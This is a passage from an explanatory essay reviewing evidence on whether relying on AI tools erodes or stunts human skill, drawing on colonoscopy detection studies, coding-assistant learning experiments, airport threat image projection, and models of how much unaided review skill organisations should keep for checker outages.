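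Patients in the second period were slightly younger (a median of 59 years instead of 62), which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men (45% instead of 38%), which would raise it. When Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the estimated effect of AI exposure stayed about the same. But adjustment can only account for recorded differences, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients.

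Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on January 1, 2022, in the middle of the second period. The centres filled the free slots with people from the waiting list for diagnostic colonoscopies. These patients may have been less urgent cases than those the same doctors had seen in the autumn, and the published data don't show how many adenomas they had.

The colonoscopies done with AI give another reason to suspect that the patients had changed. Their detection rate was 25.3%, lower than the doctors' 28.4% before they had any AI, even though an earlier trial had found that this tool raised detection by about a fifth. If the patients had stayed the same and only unaided searching had got worse, detection with AI should have been at least as high as before. The figures look roughly as if something had lowered detection both with and without AI, and the tool had made up part of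 the loss.

This argument has two problems. Chance could account for the gap between 25.3% and 28.4%. Careless searching could also lower detection on days with AI, because the tool can't mark what the camera misses when a doctor pulls it back too quickly or doesn't look behind a fold.

Osmani's other objection is that the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, and tired or hurried doctors may miss more. But the study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, and the doctors took on more of them because the screening work had stopped. Their total workload may have grown much less, which weakens the objection, though the paper doesn't report the total.

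The losses were also uneven. The rate for the five women among the doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. The two centres with the highest starting rates fell furthest. Regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones, probably explains some of this unevenness, but it doesn't explain why the average fell.

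In their reply to the journal's correspondents, the researchers describe the study as hypothesis-generating and call for well-designed trials to determine whether the effect is real. They concede to Levartovsky and Kopylov, two gastroenterologists in Israel, that the effect might be larger than they measured, because they left out sessile serrated lesions, a type of growth that takes more mental effort to spot. They also repeat the original paper's suggestion that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI. If the doctors in those trials searched less well on their AI-free days, the tool would have looked better by comparison. Zhou thinks this is hard to support without checking, for each trial, whether the doctors in the comparison group had used AI at all.

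The doctors could plausibly have changed how they searched, whom they examined, or both. Either change would have produced the published figures without any doctor losing the ability to recognise an adenoma.

### Norway and Japan

If the Polish doctors did lose skill, the loss should last for a while after the AI is taken away. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested this at three Norwegian clinics. Thirteen endoscopists worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Six were experienced, having done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

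| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6 doctors) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7 doctors) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only clear change was that the inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. Once they lost it, their detection rate was not significantly different from its starting level, after adjusting for differences between patients. Three of the experienced doctors improved between the first and last phases, and three got worse. The results for that group are compatible with a final rate anywhere between about 23%, which would be a fall, and about 31%, which would be a rise. The experienced doctors may therefore have lost some skill, but their drop was probably smaller, in proportion, than the Polish one.

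Pedersen and colleagues, whose team includes a researcher from the Polish study, think both results could be right. The Polish doctors switched between days with AI and days without it, while the Norwegians had stopped using AI altogether. Any bad effect might therefore disappear once the tool is gone, which fits a change of habits better than a loss of ability.

This would only partly reassure an organisation worried about outages. A doctor whose AI fails this morning is in much the same position as the Polish doctors on an AI-free day, because she still has her habits from the day before, when the AI was working. The Norwegian figures are averages over the whole of the last phase, which lasted months, so a bad first week could easily go unnoticed. The less experienced doctors may also have lost some skill but made up for it through ordinary learning, since they were on average about 17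 months further into the study by the last phase. Three of the seven did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in that phase.

A study at a Japanese hospital matches the Polish conditions more closely and covers a much longer period. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) followed a hospital that put AI tools in half of its endoscopy rooms from January 2021 to December 2023. Its 53 endoscopists (*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026) worked both with and without the tool throughout. The researchers matched patients in the two kinds of room on their recorded characteristics, leaving 4,712 for analysis. Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the tool arrived later did better without it, while those below 25% stayed about the same.

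Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years is long enough for doctors to improve for reasons unrelated to AI, so general progress could hide a small harmful effect. The editorial published with the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, also lists as limits that the study covered a single hospital and that developers of the AI system were on the research team. The editorial mistakenly says that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors, when all 19 doctors in that study were highly experienced.

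Critics have also questioned whether the patients in the two kinds of room were alike. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that doctors found more invasive cancers without AI than with it, and wonder whether the tool distracts doctors with trivial growths. Okumura's team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small (31 cancers without AI and 16 with it) and that the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across. Doctors would rarely miss cancers that size with or without AI, so the team thinks an unmeasured difference between the patients is more likely. This is a sensible defence of the tool, but if sicker patients did end up in the rooms without AI, they may also have made unaided detection look better than it was.

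Together, the three studies give little support to the idea that a detection tool weakens an experienced doctor's ability within a few months, but some support to the idea that people search less well on days without the tool that fall between days of using it.

### Learning a Python library

The best-known experiment on never-skilling comes from software. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Anthropic researchers Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied programmers learning Trio, a Python library for handling several operations at once. According to InfoQ (2026), the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers who had used Python every week for at least a year, and none knew Trio. The researchers gave an AI assistant to a randomly chosen group. Everyone completed two coding tasks and then, without AI, took a quiz that included reading and debugging code.

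The blog post *AI Coding Assistants May Hinder Skill Development* (2026), drawing on Anthropic's account, reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group that coded by hand averaged 67%. The difference is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter fewer marks for the AI group, although many reports describe it as "17% lower". The effect size was 0.74, which would place the average AI user about 23rd from the bottom among 100 people who had coded by hand. This estimate is rough because the study had so few participants, and by a standard calculation the true effect could be between about 0.2 and 1.3.

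The largest gap was on debugging questions, which test the skill the engineer needed when the checking service went down. The AI group gained little in exchange, since they were not significantly faster on average.

The programmers who used AI may have learned less partly because they ran into fewer errors. The Decoder reports that the group without AI hit many more errors specific to Trio, and that working through them apparently helped people understand how the library works. When an assistant supplies correct code, the programmer doesn't see the error or have to work out what it means.

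The results also varied with how people used the assistant. Those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, about as well as the average participant without AI. Those who had it write the code for them scored below 40%. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of experiments in this area, points out that participants chose their own approach. The scores therefore don't establish that programmers should ask questions and write the code themselves. Someone who asks how a library works may be more curious, or a better programmer to begin with, and might have scored well under any conditions.

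The gap may not last. A programmer who learned Trio with AI help might catch up after using it for a month, or might never catch up if she keeps delegating every task that would teach her.

### Asking for answers and asking for explanations

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes three other experiments that randomly assigned people to work with or without access to AI and then tested what they had learned. The table compares them with the Trio study.

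| Experiment | Participants | Result | How it varied with use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin (2026) | 52 programmers | Lower quiz scores without AI (effect size 0.74) | Worst for those who delegated the coding |
| Liu and colleagues (2026) | 1,222 people in several trials | Better work with AI, worse without it afterwards (about 0.42) | Harm concentrated among those who asked for solutions instead of hints |
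| Fan and colleagues (2025) | 117 people writing essays | Better essays with AI, no detectable difference in knowledge gained | AI users monitored their own work less |
| Contractor and Reyes (2026) | 211 people | Higher test scores without AI afterwards (0.27), with most of the gain still there a week later | Gains concentrated among those who asked for explanations |

In the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, using AI improved participants' later performance without it. An effect of 0.27 standard deviations would move an average student from the middle of a group of 100 to about 61st from the bottom. Participants took the test under supervision, so secret use of the assistant can't explain the improvement. Those who had used the AI to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it.

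Three of the four experiments therefore point to the same distinction between getting an answer and getting help to understand one. None of them proves it, because the researchers randomised access to the AI but let people choose how to use it. A proper test would also randomise the kind of help people get.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey. Some classes practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. Others used a tutor version of the same model, which had teachers' guidance on each problem and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer. A third group had only their books and notes. Students with either kind of AI solved many more practice problems than those without. In a later exam that everyone took without help, students who had used the ordinary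 chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. The tutor version removed most of this harm.

The classes didn't choose their version, so a difference in curiosity or ability can't easily explain why the tutor did less damage. Students who used the tutor did far better during practice than those who worked from books, but not noticeably better in the exam. A company that judged training by how well people perform with the AI's help would have rated both versions a success.

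In each experiment where people did worse after using AI, the AI had offered to do the step they were supposed to be learning. This mechanism doesn't seem specific to schools, although school mathematics is very different from engineering work, and a student who wants to finish the homework has different motives from an employee whose job depends on understanding the system.

### Trainees who did better after learning with AI

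The most favourable workplace result also comes from colonoscopy in Poland. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six endoscopists who had each completed at least 500 supervised colonoscopies, three trained with an AI detection tool and three without. In the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each doctor did without AI after training, those who had trained with it found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. The gap was proportionally larger for the flatter lesions that are easy to miss (12.5% against 7.1%).

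Trainees may learn from the tool's corrections. When it marks a faint patch on the screen, the trainee looks again and sees why, and after a few hundred such corrections she may start to notice these patches herself. She also still does everything else by hand. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that frequent alerts taught the trainees to inspect more thoroughly. Their slightly longer inspections are consistent with this, but the times were missing for 38% of the patients.

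The study included 6,000 patients, but its comparison of training rests on only three doctors in each group, who were not randomly assigned. Orzeszko and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%. With differences that large between individuals, three doctors could easily outperform another three by five points for reasons unrelated to how they trained. The Norwegian study, with seven inexperienced doctors, found no lasting improvement that could be distinguished from chance.

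The claim that AI can teach people to see better is plausible but not well tested. A detection tool also differs from an assistant that writes code, because the tool gives feedback on a search the trainee is already doing. The closest equivalent in software would be an AI reviewer that comments on code the junior engineer has written herself.

### What researchers have measured over hours, months and years

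The evidence is strongest for the first few hours. In several randomised experiments, people who used AI while learning came away knowing less than people who didn't, even when their work at the time was as good or better. Contractor and Reyes found the opposite, so the harm isn't inevitable. We can be moderately confident that the type of help explains much of the difference in results, because Bastani and colleagues varied it deliberately and the other experiments support the same conclusion.

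Very little is known about how much these learners retain. Of the four experiments in the table, only the one by Contractor and Reyes has reported results from a test a week later. Someone who struggled through the errors by hand might keep more of what she learned than the immediate quiz suggests, in which case the experiments understate how much using AI reduces learning. Or both groups might forget most of what they learned within six months, and the difference would hardly matter.

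The evidence on how using AI affects skills over months is observational and contradictory, and almost all of it comes from one procedure, colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly tested whether clinicians retain their skills after using AI, the Polish one. Radiologists have worked with detection software for a long time, but the only evidence on them covered here is the experiment in which readers did worse when they expected help, which measures reliance on an aid rather than lost skill. No studies of lawyers comparable to the colonoscopy studies have turned up, although lawyers too now hand over a good deal of reading and drafting to AI.

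Apart from the Japanese hospital, there is little evidence on what happens over years. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) compares successive cohorts of learners and finds that newer cohorts practise in a different style, consistent with getting help from AI. Existing learners did not switch to this style, so the change came with the newcomers. The paper says this does not show that AI caused the change.

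The longer studies also concern automation that leaves most of the work to the person. An endoscopist with a detection tool still handles the camera, inspects the whole bowel and makes every decision, so she practises most of her skill on every patient. An engineer who has agents write, test and review her code practises very little of her skill, so the Japanese result doesn't show that she would keep it after three years. She is more like the participants who let the assistant write everything and scored below 40%, except that she once knew how to do the work herself. No study has yet followed people like her for long enough to measure how much of that knowledge they keep.

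## How much unaided skill to keep, and how to test for it

An employer whose engineers leave most of the coding to agents can decide how well they must be able to check code by hand, and then test whether they still can, without waiting years for a study of people like them. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, set out a method for both. They start from one kind of error that the organisation must catch, such as a change that would stop payments, and work out how much skill people need to catch it when the automated checker is missing. Their figures for how organisations perform come from simulations with inputs chosen for illustration, not from measurements of real teams, so they help to explain the argument but don't show how large the effects would be in practice.

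### Hits, false alarms and d'

Suppose the manager gives the engineer 200 code changes to review without AI, 100 of them faulty. She rejects 95 of the faulty changes, a hit rate of 95%, but she also rejects 90 of the 100 sound ones, a false-alarm rate of 90%. Someone who rejected every change unread would have a hit rate of 100%. A colleague who rejects 70 of the faulty changes and only five of the sound ones is a much better reviewer, so a useful measure has to account for false alarms as well as hits.

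The usual measure is the sensitivity index, d' (pronounced "d-prime"), which is different from the effect size d used for skill decay. Reading a change leaves the engineer more or less suspicious of it. Faulty changes make her more suspicious on average, but some sound ones look odd and some faulty ones look fine, so her suspicion follows two overlapping bell curves, one for each kind of change. She rejects whatever raises her suspicion above some threshold. If she lowers the threshold, she catches more faults and also rejects more sound changes, but she is no better at telling them apart. That ability depends on how far apart the centres of the two curves are. Measured in standard deviations, this distance is d':

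d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. Half of the curve lies below the centre, so z(50%) is 0. Ninety per cent lies below 1.282, so z(90%) is 1.282. Similarly, z(95%) is 1.645 and z(5%) is −1.645. The engineer's d' is therefore 1.645 − 1.282, or 0.36, and her colleague's is 0.524 + 1.645, or 2.17.

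Now suppose the team must catch 90% of faulty changes during an outage while rejecting no more than 5% of sound ones. To meet the 5% limit, an engineer must set her threshold 1.645 standard deviations above the centre of the curve for sound changes. She will catch 90% of faulty changes only if the centre of their curve is another 1.282 standard deviations above that threshold. She therefore needs a d' of 2.926, the sum of the two distances before rounding.

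This is a demanding standard, but people in some jobs seem to reach it. *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* compares the decisions of security inspectors and a detection model on 33,819 X-ray images. By its counts, the inspectors caught 90.3% of the images that should have been rejected and wrongly rejected 4.9% of the others. The machine caught 96.1% but wrongly rejected 19.7%. The inspectors therefore had a higher d' than the machine, 2.96 against 2.61, even though their hit rate was lower. Both hit rates are probably too high, because the counts leave out any dangerous images that both the inspectors and the machine cleared.

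Even d' can mislead, because it assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, analysed an experiment in which 31 airport screeners inspected simulated bags, sometimes with an instruction to reject them more readily. Under that instruction their d' fell, as if they had become less skilled, although they had only moved their threshold. A possible explanation is that some dangerous items are much harder to spot than others, which widens the curve for dangerous bags. Software faults also vary in difficulty, so code reviewers may well have the same problem. An alternative index allows for the difference in width:

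d_a = √(2 ÷ (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

The value s is the width of the curve for harmless bags divided by the width of the curve for dangerous ones. If the widths are equal, s is 1 and d_a is the same as d'. In the 31 screeners' results, d_a stayed constant with s at 0.6, and a second experiment with 124 screeners gave an s of 0.5. With s at 0.5, the inspectors compared with the machine have a d_a of 2.69 and the machine has 2.77, so they are roughly level. Sterchi and colleagues recommend always calculating both indices, which takes little extra work once someone has counted the false alarms.

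### From a target to a reserve

A detection target sets how good people must be on the day they are needed. To turn it into a reserve, Gan and Gan measure skill as d'², because d'² can be added and subtracted and d' can't. For example, someone who perfectly combines two independent sources of evidence, with d' values of 3 and 4, has a d' of 5 (because 3² + 4² = 5²). Gan and Gan then subtract what people without the specialist training could manage, which they set at 0.25 in their example. Catching 90% of faults at a 5% false-alarm rate requires a d' of 2.926, or a d'² of 8.56, of which trained skill must supply 8.31.

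The team also has to hold this level until help arrives. Call the skill it has at the start of the outage K and the level it needs R. Suppose a share q of its skill survives each period, and training that starts on the day of the outage takes L periods to have any effect. Skill is K at the start, qK one period later and q²K after two. The new training first helps after L periods, so the last decision the team must make without it comes after L − 1 periods, when its skill is down to q^(L−1) × K. If this is still enough, every earlier decision was covered too. The condition is therefore:

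K ≥ R ÷ q^(L−1)

With q at 0.9 and L at 4, a team that starts with exactly the skill it needs has 90% of the requirement after one period, 81% after two and 72.9% after three. To still have enough after three periods, it must start with 1 ÷ 0.729, or 1.372 times the requirement. For the 90% target, that is 11.4 units of skill instead of 8.31. A team with 11.4 units catches about 96% of faults when the outage begins and 90% three periods later. A team that starts with 8.31 units catches 90% of faults at first and about 81% three periods later.

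For this reason, a promise to retrain people when the checker fails does not count as a reserve. Even if excellent courses started that same morning, the engineer would have to decide on the payment fix with the skill she already had. Training already under way can reduce the reserve needed. In the example above, if courses booked last year add 0.1 units each period, they offset the 0.1 lost, so a team that starts with the required 1 unit needs no extra stock.

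Gan and Gan chose the 10% loss for convenience, but as a monthly rate it isn't far-fetched. Skill that fades by 10% a month halves in about six and a half months, and participants in the Psychological Bulletin synthesis lost half their training gains in accuracy in the same time, on average. They were mostly new learners, and their tests used different units, so a veteran team may lose much less. At this rate, if new reviewers took a year to become useful, a team facing a year-long outage would need about 3.2 times the required skill at the start.

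The rule can also require more than a team needs. An outage that ends before the new training takes effect needs cover only while it lasts, so if the periods are months, a three-week shutdown like the one in June requires no extra stock. Reviewing by hand during the outage may keep people in practice. A team that can safely wait, or has a second checker, may need little or no human reserve.

### Why a better checker can leave people weaker

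Gan and Gan simulate three organisations whose checkers differ in quality. Each organisation chooses how much manual practice and training to pay for, bears the full cost of the errors it misses, and knows how fast skill fades. The false-alarm rate is 5% throughout. After a long time without trouble, the checker fails.

| Checker (simulated) | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught with checker working | At first moment of outage | 5 periods later | 10 periods later |
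|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker misses fewer than 1% of errors while the checker works and nearly 80% when it stops. People with no specialist training would miss 87.4%, so the organisation's reviewers have kept very little unaided skill.

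In the simulation, teams have less reason to practise when the checker is good because extra skill catches fewer additional errors, not because they are complacent. By the model's formulas, adding a third unit of skill to a team with two would catch about 120 more of every 1,000 errors without a checker, about 75 more with the weakest checker, and about one more with the best, which already catches almost everything. Practice reduces output by the same amount in each case, because people working by hand produce less than the machine would. An organisation that weighs this lost output against the errors caught will stop practice that hardly reduces its errors, even though the same practice would be very valuable in an outage.

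Letting unaided skill decline may be the right choice. In a long simulation that includes outages, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, and the one with the weakest checker misses 15.0%. During outages alone, though, the organisation with the best checker misses 41.3% and the other misses 23.0%. A company that cares only about its total number of errors should take the better checker and accept weaker staff. If a single missed error could do unacceptable damage, the company needs a minimum standard that people must meet on any day the checker might fail, and it can't rely on ordinary cost-cutting to produce one. With a minimum standard, the company also doesn't have to estimate how often rare outages happen, which it can seldom learn from its own records.

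A manager also can't judge how ready people are from the checker's average uptime, because a checker could be missing 20% of the time through many brief failures or a few long ones. In the simulation, outages last about eight periods on average, so an organisation has good reason to start rebuilding skill when an outage begins and less reason to maintain it beforehand. The recovery in the table is also fairly fast, because training takes effect after a single period. If training took four periods to take effect, detection would stay near its starting level, or fall further, for the first few decisions.

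A team with too little skill can partly compensate by lowering its threshold and sending more changes back. If it accepts a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5%, the share of errors caught at the start of the outage rises from 21.5% to 50.6% for the organisation with the best checker, and from 50.0% to 78.9% for the intermediate one. One sound change in five then has to wait, which may be tolerable for a few days. These gains assume that the bell curves for sound and faulty changes are equally wide. If faults in code vary in difficulty as much as dangerous items in baggage do (s = 0.5), a reviewer who catches 50% of errors at the stricter setting would catch only about 66% at the looser one.

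### When the result doesn't hold

Gan and Gan's result holds only if human skill and the checker are substitutes, so that more of one makes the other less useful. Some tools make skill more useful instead. A program that lists every system a change touches might be of little use to a beginner, while an engineer who knows those systems could see at once which one will break. Better versions of such a tool would make her skill more valuable and give her employer a reason to maintain that skill.

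The limit on false alarms matters as well. Let x be the d' of the people and the checker together, and a the height of the threshold, which is 1.645 when the false-alarm rate is 5%. Skill and checking are substitutes wherever

x² − ax + 1 > 0

This is true for every x if a is below 2, which corresponds to a false-alarm rate above 2.28%. At a limit of 1%, a is 2.326 and the expression is negative when x is between 0.57 and 1.76. In that range the team catches about 4% to 28% of errors, because few faulty changes look suspicious enough to pass such a high threshold. Extra evidence from either source brings more faulty changes close to the threshold, which makes further evidence from the other source more useful. The exception is narrow, though. Gan and Gan prove that a better checker still reduces investment in skill if the existing checker catches at least half of the errors without specialist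 help. A checker that a company trusts with most of its code would probably meet that condition.

Skill also has to be useful while the checker works. In the model of Singh and colleagues, people's skill matters only when the AI fails, so improving a working AI does not by itself make the skill less valuable. The organisation also has to respond by cutting practice, which it may not do if, for instance, training is cheap or regulators require regular tests, as they do for licensed reactor operators. Less practice may also do little harm if skill in the task fades very slowly.

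No study has tested the mechanism directly. The accountants who came to rely on near-flawless software fit the pattern, with one difference. Rinta-Kahila attributes their loss of skill to complacency, while the managers in the simulation foresee the loss and accept it. A real company could end up weaker than the simulated one if it cuts practice and fails to notice what it has lost.

### Testing people with and without the checker

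Gan and Gan propose a test that begins with cases the reviewers have never seen and for which independent experts have settled the right answer. Natural errors are often too rare to supply enough cases, so the organisation can seed errors into work that experts have already verified. It also needs plenty of clean cases to count false alarms. A high score on seeded errors is weak evidence that reviewers would catch kinds of error that nobody thought to seed. The cases should also resemble what people would face in an outage. If a checker fails because the software has changed beyond what the checker was built for, reviewers will be looking at unfamiliar code, and a test on familiar code would overstate their skill.

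People then review comparable sets of cases with the checker and without it, and the checker reviews the cases alone. The results for the intermediate organisation in the simulation would look like this:

| Who reviews (simulated) | Errors caught at a 5% false-alarm rate | d' | d'² |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 50.0% | 1.645 | 2.71 |
| Checker alone | 80.4% | 2.500 | 6.25 |
| People with the checker | 91.1% | 2.993 | 8.96 |

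The first two values of d'² add up to the third, as they should if people and the checker contribute independent evidence and the people use all of it. Suppose a real team with the same separate scores caught only 85% of errors when it used the checker. Its combined d'² would be about 7.2, well short of 8.96. The people and the checker may be noticing the same things, or people may be deferring to the checker when their own judgement was right, which is automation bias. The test measures the combined loss from both but can't separate them. If the checker gives only a pass or fail mark, that would also explain part of the gap, because the mark conveys less than a graded score. A combined result above 8.96 would suggest that people and the checker make each other more useful, and that the warning about better checkers may not apply.

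Testing the checker alone also shows whether it has lost accuracy without anyone declaring an outage. If its d' drops on new cases taken from current work, the organisation should treat the drop as a failure and rely on its reserve from the moment it notices.

The tests need to be fairly large. With 100 faulty and 100 clean cases, the standard error for this organisation is about 0.25 for d' and about 0.8 for d'². Most of the uncertainty comes from the clean cases. A reviewer with a true false-alarm rate of 5% will wrongly reject five of 100 clean cases on average, but could easily reject two or nine by chance. Raising the number of clean cases to 400 reduces the standard error of d' to 0.16.

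Even the smaller test can show that the team, at 2.71, is far below the 8.56 it would need to catch 90% of errors, but it can't show how fast skill is fading. The simulated organisation would lose 0.37 units of skill in one period without practice. By a standard calculation, a test with an 80% chance of detecting that loss would need about 7,500 faulty cases and as many clean ones, both before and after the period. Split among a team of 25, that is still 300 of each per person for each test, which is a lot of reviewing. It is more practical to wait several periods between tests, so that the loss is larger, or to combine results from many people.

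After enough tests, the organisation can estimate q by comparing each score with the one before and with records of how much practice and training people had in between. A simple comparison makes the estimate of q too low, because the drop that tends to follow a lucky score (regression to the mean) looks like fading skill. Gan and Gan correct for this by dividing each test into two halves and scoring them separately, since luck in one half doesn't carry over to the other. The organisation can get the lag L from training records of how long earlier recruits took to become competent.

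These repeated tests would reveal a decline but not its cause, as in the Polish colonoscopy study. Gan and Gan therefore suggest introducing a checker to different teams in random order and testing everyone without it as the rollout proceeds. Teams still waiting for the checker would show what happens in the same months without it. If some teams, chosen at random, also received extra training, the study could show whether training makes up for the lost practice.

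### Fictional threats in airport baggage

Airports have used seeded errors on a large scale for years. Schwaninger and Wales trace the principle to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors. In the airport version, called threat image projection, the X-ray machine occasionally inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system shows whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the inserted picture, so the test can't hide a real threat.

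*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), in the version that applied in the UK in January 2023, requires the system to give screeners no hint that a fictional item is coming, vary where the items appear, and store each person's results for at least 12 months. Systems that show a picture of an entire bag, instead of adding an item to a real one, need a library large enough that a screener is unlikely to see the same bag twice within a year.

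*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether the scores measure detection skill. It analysed 1,199,838 fictional threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system added one to 2.9% of bags. The X-ray machines had no automated explosives detection, so the scores measured what screeners could find unaided.

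It took about 100 images to tell good screeners from weaker ones with a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people and the rest is chance. That is adequate for comparing groups, but decisions about someone's job call for at least 0.8 and ideally 0.9. As screeners' scores rose, the test became less informative because nearly everyone was close to the maximum. A reliability of 0.7 took 93 images in the first six months and 189 in the last six months, when a reliability of 0.9 would have required 728, more than any screener saw. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace easy images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

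Screeners' scores on fictional threats predicted how well they caught real ones. In 1,184 covert tests, people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags, and screeners caught 79% of the items. A screener whose score was one standard deviation above average had nearly 50% higher odds of success, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. But screeners caught a larger share of the fictional items than of the real ones, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that someone would stop 90% of real threats. The scores are still useful for comparing people or tracking a group over time.

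Some fictional threats are easy to spot because they look unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 of these images and found that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene. A weapon might appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it. These problems affected 65% of images with the item among loose belongings in a tray, but only 8% of those with the item in a bag. Screeners who learn to spot such flaws will score well without getting better at finding weapons. Similarly, an engineer could learn to recognise planted bugs if they were all written in a style that nobody on her team uses.

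Buser and colleagues also couldn't calculate false-alarm rates, and therefore d', from the airport data, because the system counted bags that screeners rejected for oversized liquids or badly packed electronics together with false alarms. Some screeners may have scored well partly by rejecting more bags. Showing complete pictures of harmless bags would solve this, since any rejection would then be a mistake.

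The images measure screeners' skill, but it is less certain that they maintain it. They should help somewhat, because people tend to miss things they rarely see, and the images expose screeners to threats more often and provide feedback. Maguire and Dunn drew up an early American plan to test whether the images improve and maintain screeners' performance alongside a machine that detects explosives automatically, a situation close to that of an engineer with an AI reviewer. At Buser's airport, hit rates rose over the four years, but screeners may have grown familiar with the pictures, since the airport had to replace only some of them each year. If a screener only ever meets fictional threats, the feedback may also teach her to assume a bag is safe as soon as the system indicates that it contains no fictional item. Covert tests with real objects help prevent this.

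A programme like this can also lapse without anyone in charge noticing. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, examined the American version in 2016 and found in *Aviation Security* that nearly 14% of airports sent no results to the national database in 2013. The Transportation Security Administration, which runs the checkpoints, had switched off the fictional images for an extended period because of software problems with new X-ray machines. It had no process for checking that every airport had submitted its data. GAO recommended that the agency collect complete results, and later recorded the recommendation as implemented.

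The same audit found that screeners did worse when an outside contractor repeated the covert tests at 40 airports than they had when local staff ran them. Officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret, and staff at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted said they had difficulty finding testers the screeners wouldn't recognise. A software team that has its own senior engineer plant the faults could have the same problem, especially if she tells colleagues about the test.

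Code review also offers far fewer cases than a checkpoint. Screeners at the airport in Buser's study saw an average of 345 fictional threats every six months. At the same rate of planted faults, an engineer who reviewed 20 changes a day by hand would see about 70 in six months, too few for a reliable individual score. An engineer whose agents do nearly all the reviewing would see almost none, so her employer would have to hold separate sessions of unaided review with a much higher share of faulty changes. People who expect many faults reject more readily, so her hit rate in these sessions would probably overstate what she would catch on a normal day, making the false-alarm count even more important. The team would also need an equivalent of the second look at the bag, to remove every planted fault before the code can reach customers.

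## What a skill reserve costs and who will pay for it

An employer whose reviewers do badly on such tests can give them more work to do by hand. But the AI probably does that work better, so practice lowers output today and builds skill that the employer may never need. In 2026 several groups of researchers built mathematical models of this trade-off. They assumed most of the numbers, so a company can't use the models to set a training budget. The models are more useful for explaining how a firm, a manager and an employee can each make sensible choices and still end up with too little skill between them.

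### Output now against skill later

Singh and colleagues model a firm that decides, in each of two periods, how much of the work to route through an employee and how much to leave to the AI. They separate the AI's capability (how much it gets right when it works) from its reliability (how often it works). A failure is any occasion when the firm can't leave the task to the AI, such as an outage or a case outside the AI's competence.

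Suppose an employee would complete a share s of a standard workload correctly without help, and the AI completes a larger share α. The AI fails with probability π, and h is the share of the work routed through the employee. Then:

output = (1 − π) × [α − δh(α − s)] + πs

While the AI works, involving the employee pulls output down from α towards her own level, and δ sets how strongly. When the AI fails, output is simply s. Her skill in the next period is:

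next s = s + (1 − π) × [φπh − γ(1 − h)] × (α − s)

Here φ is how fast she learns from hands-on work, and γ is how fast she loses skill by leaving the work to the AI. Both effects are larger for people further below the AI's level.

The table applies these formulas to three employees, using the settings from one of Singh and colleagues' illustrations. Out of 1,000 tasks, the AI completes 500 in the first period and 600 in the second. It fails 45% of the time in the first period and 35% in the second. Nobody can change employers.

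| | Novice | Mid-level | Senior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed unaided now | 200 | 250 | 400 |
| Work the firm routes through this person | 100% | 61% | 0% |
| Tasks completed unaided next period | 237 | 253 | 384 |
| The same, with no hands-on work | 151 | 209 | 384 |

Involving the novice fully reduces output by about eight tasks in the first period. In the second, she can complete 87 more tasks unaided than she otherwise could. The AI will be unavailable 35% of the time, so this extra skill is worth about 30 tasks. However, the firm must pay a more skilled employee more, which offsets the value of about 20 of those tasks. After a small discount for the delay, the firm's net gain is about one task in 1,000.

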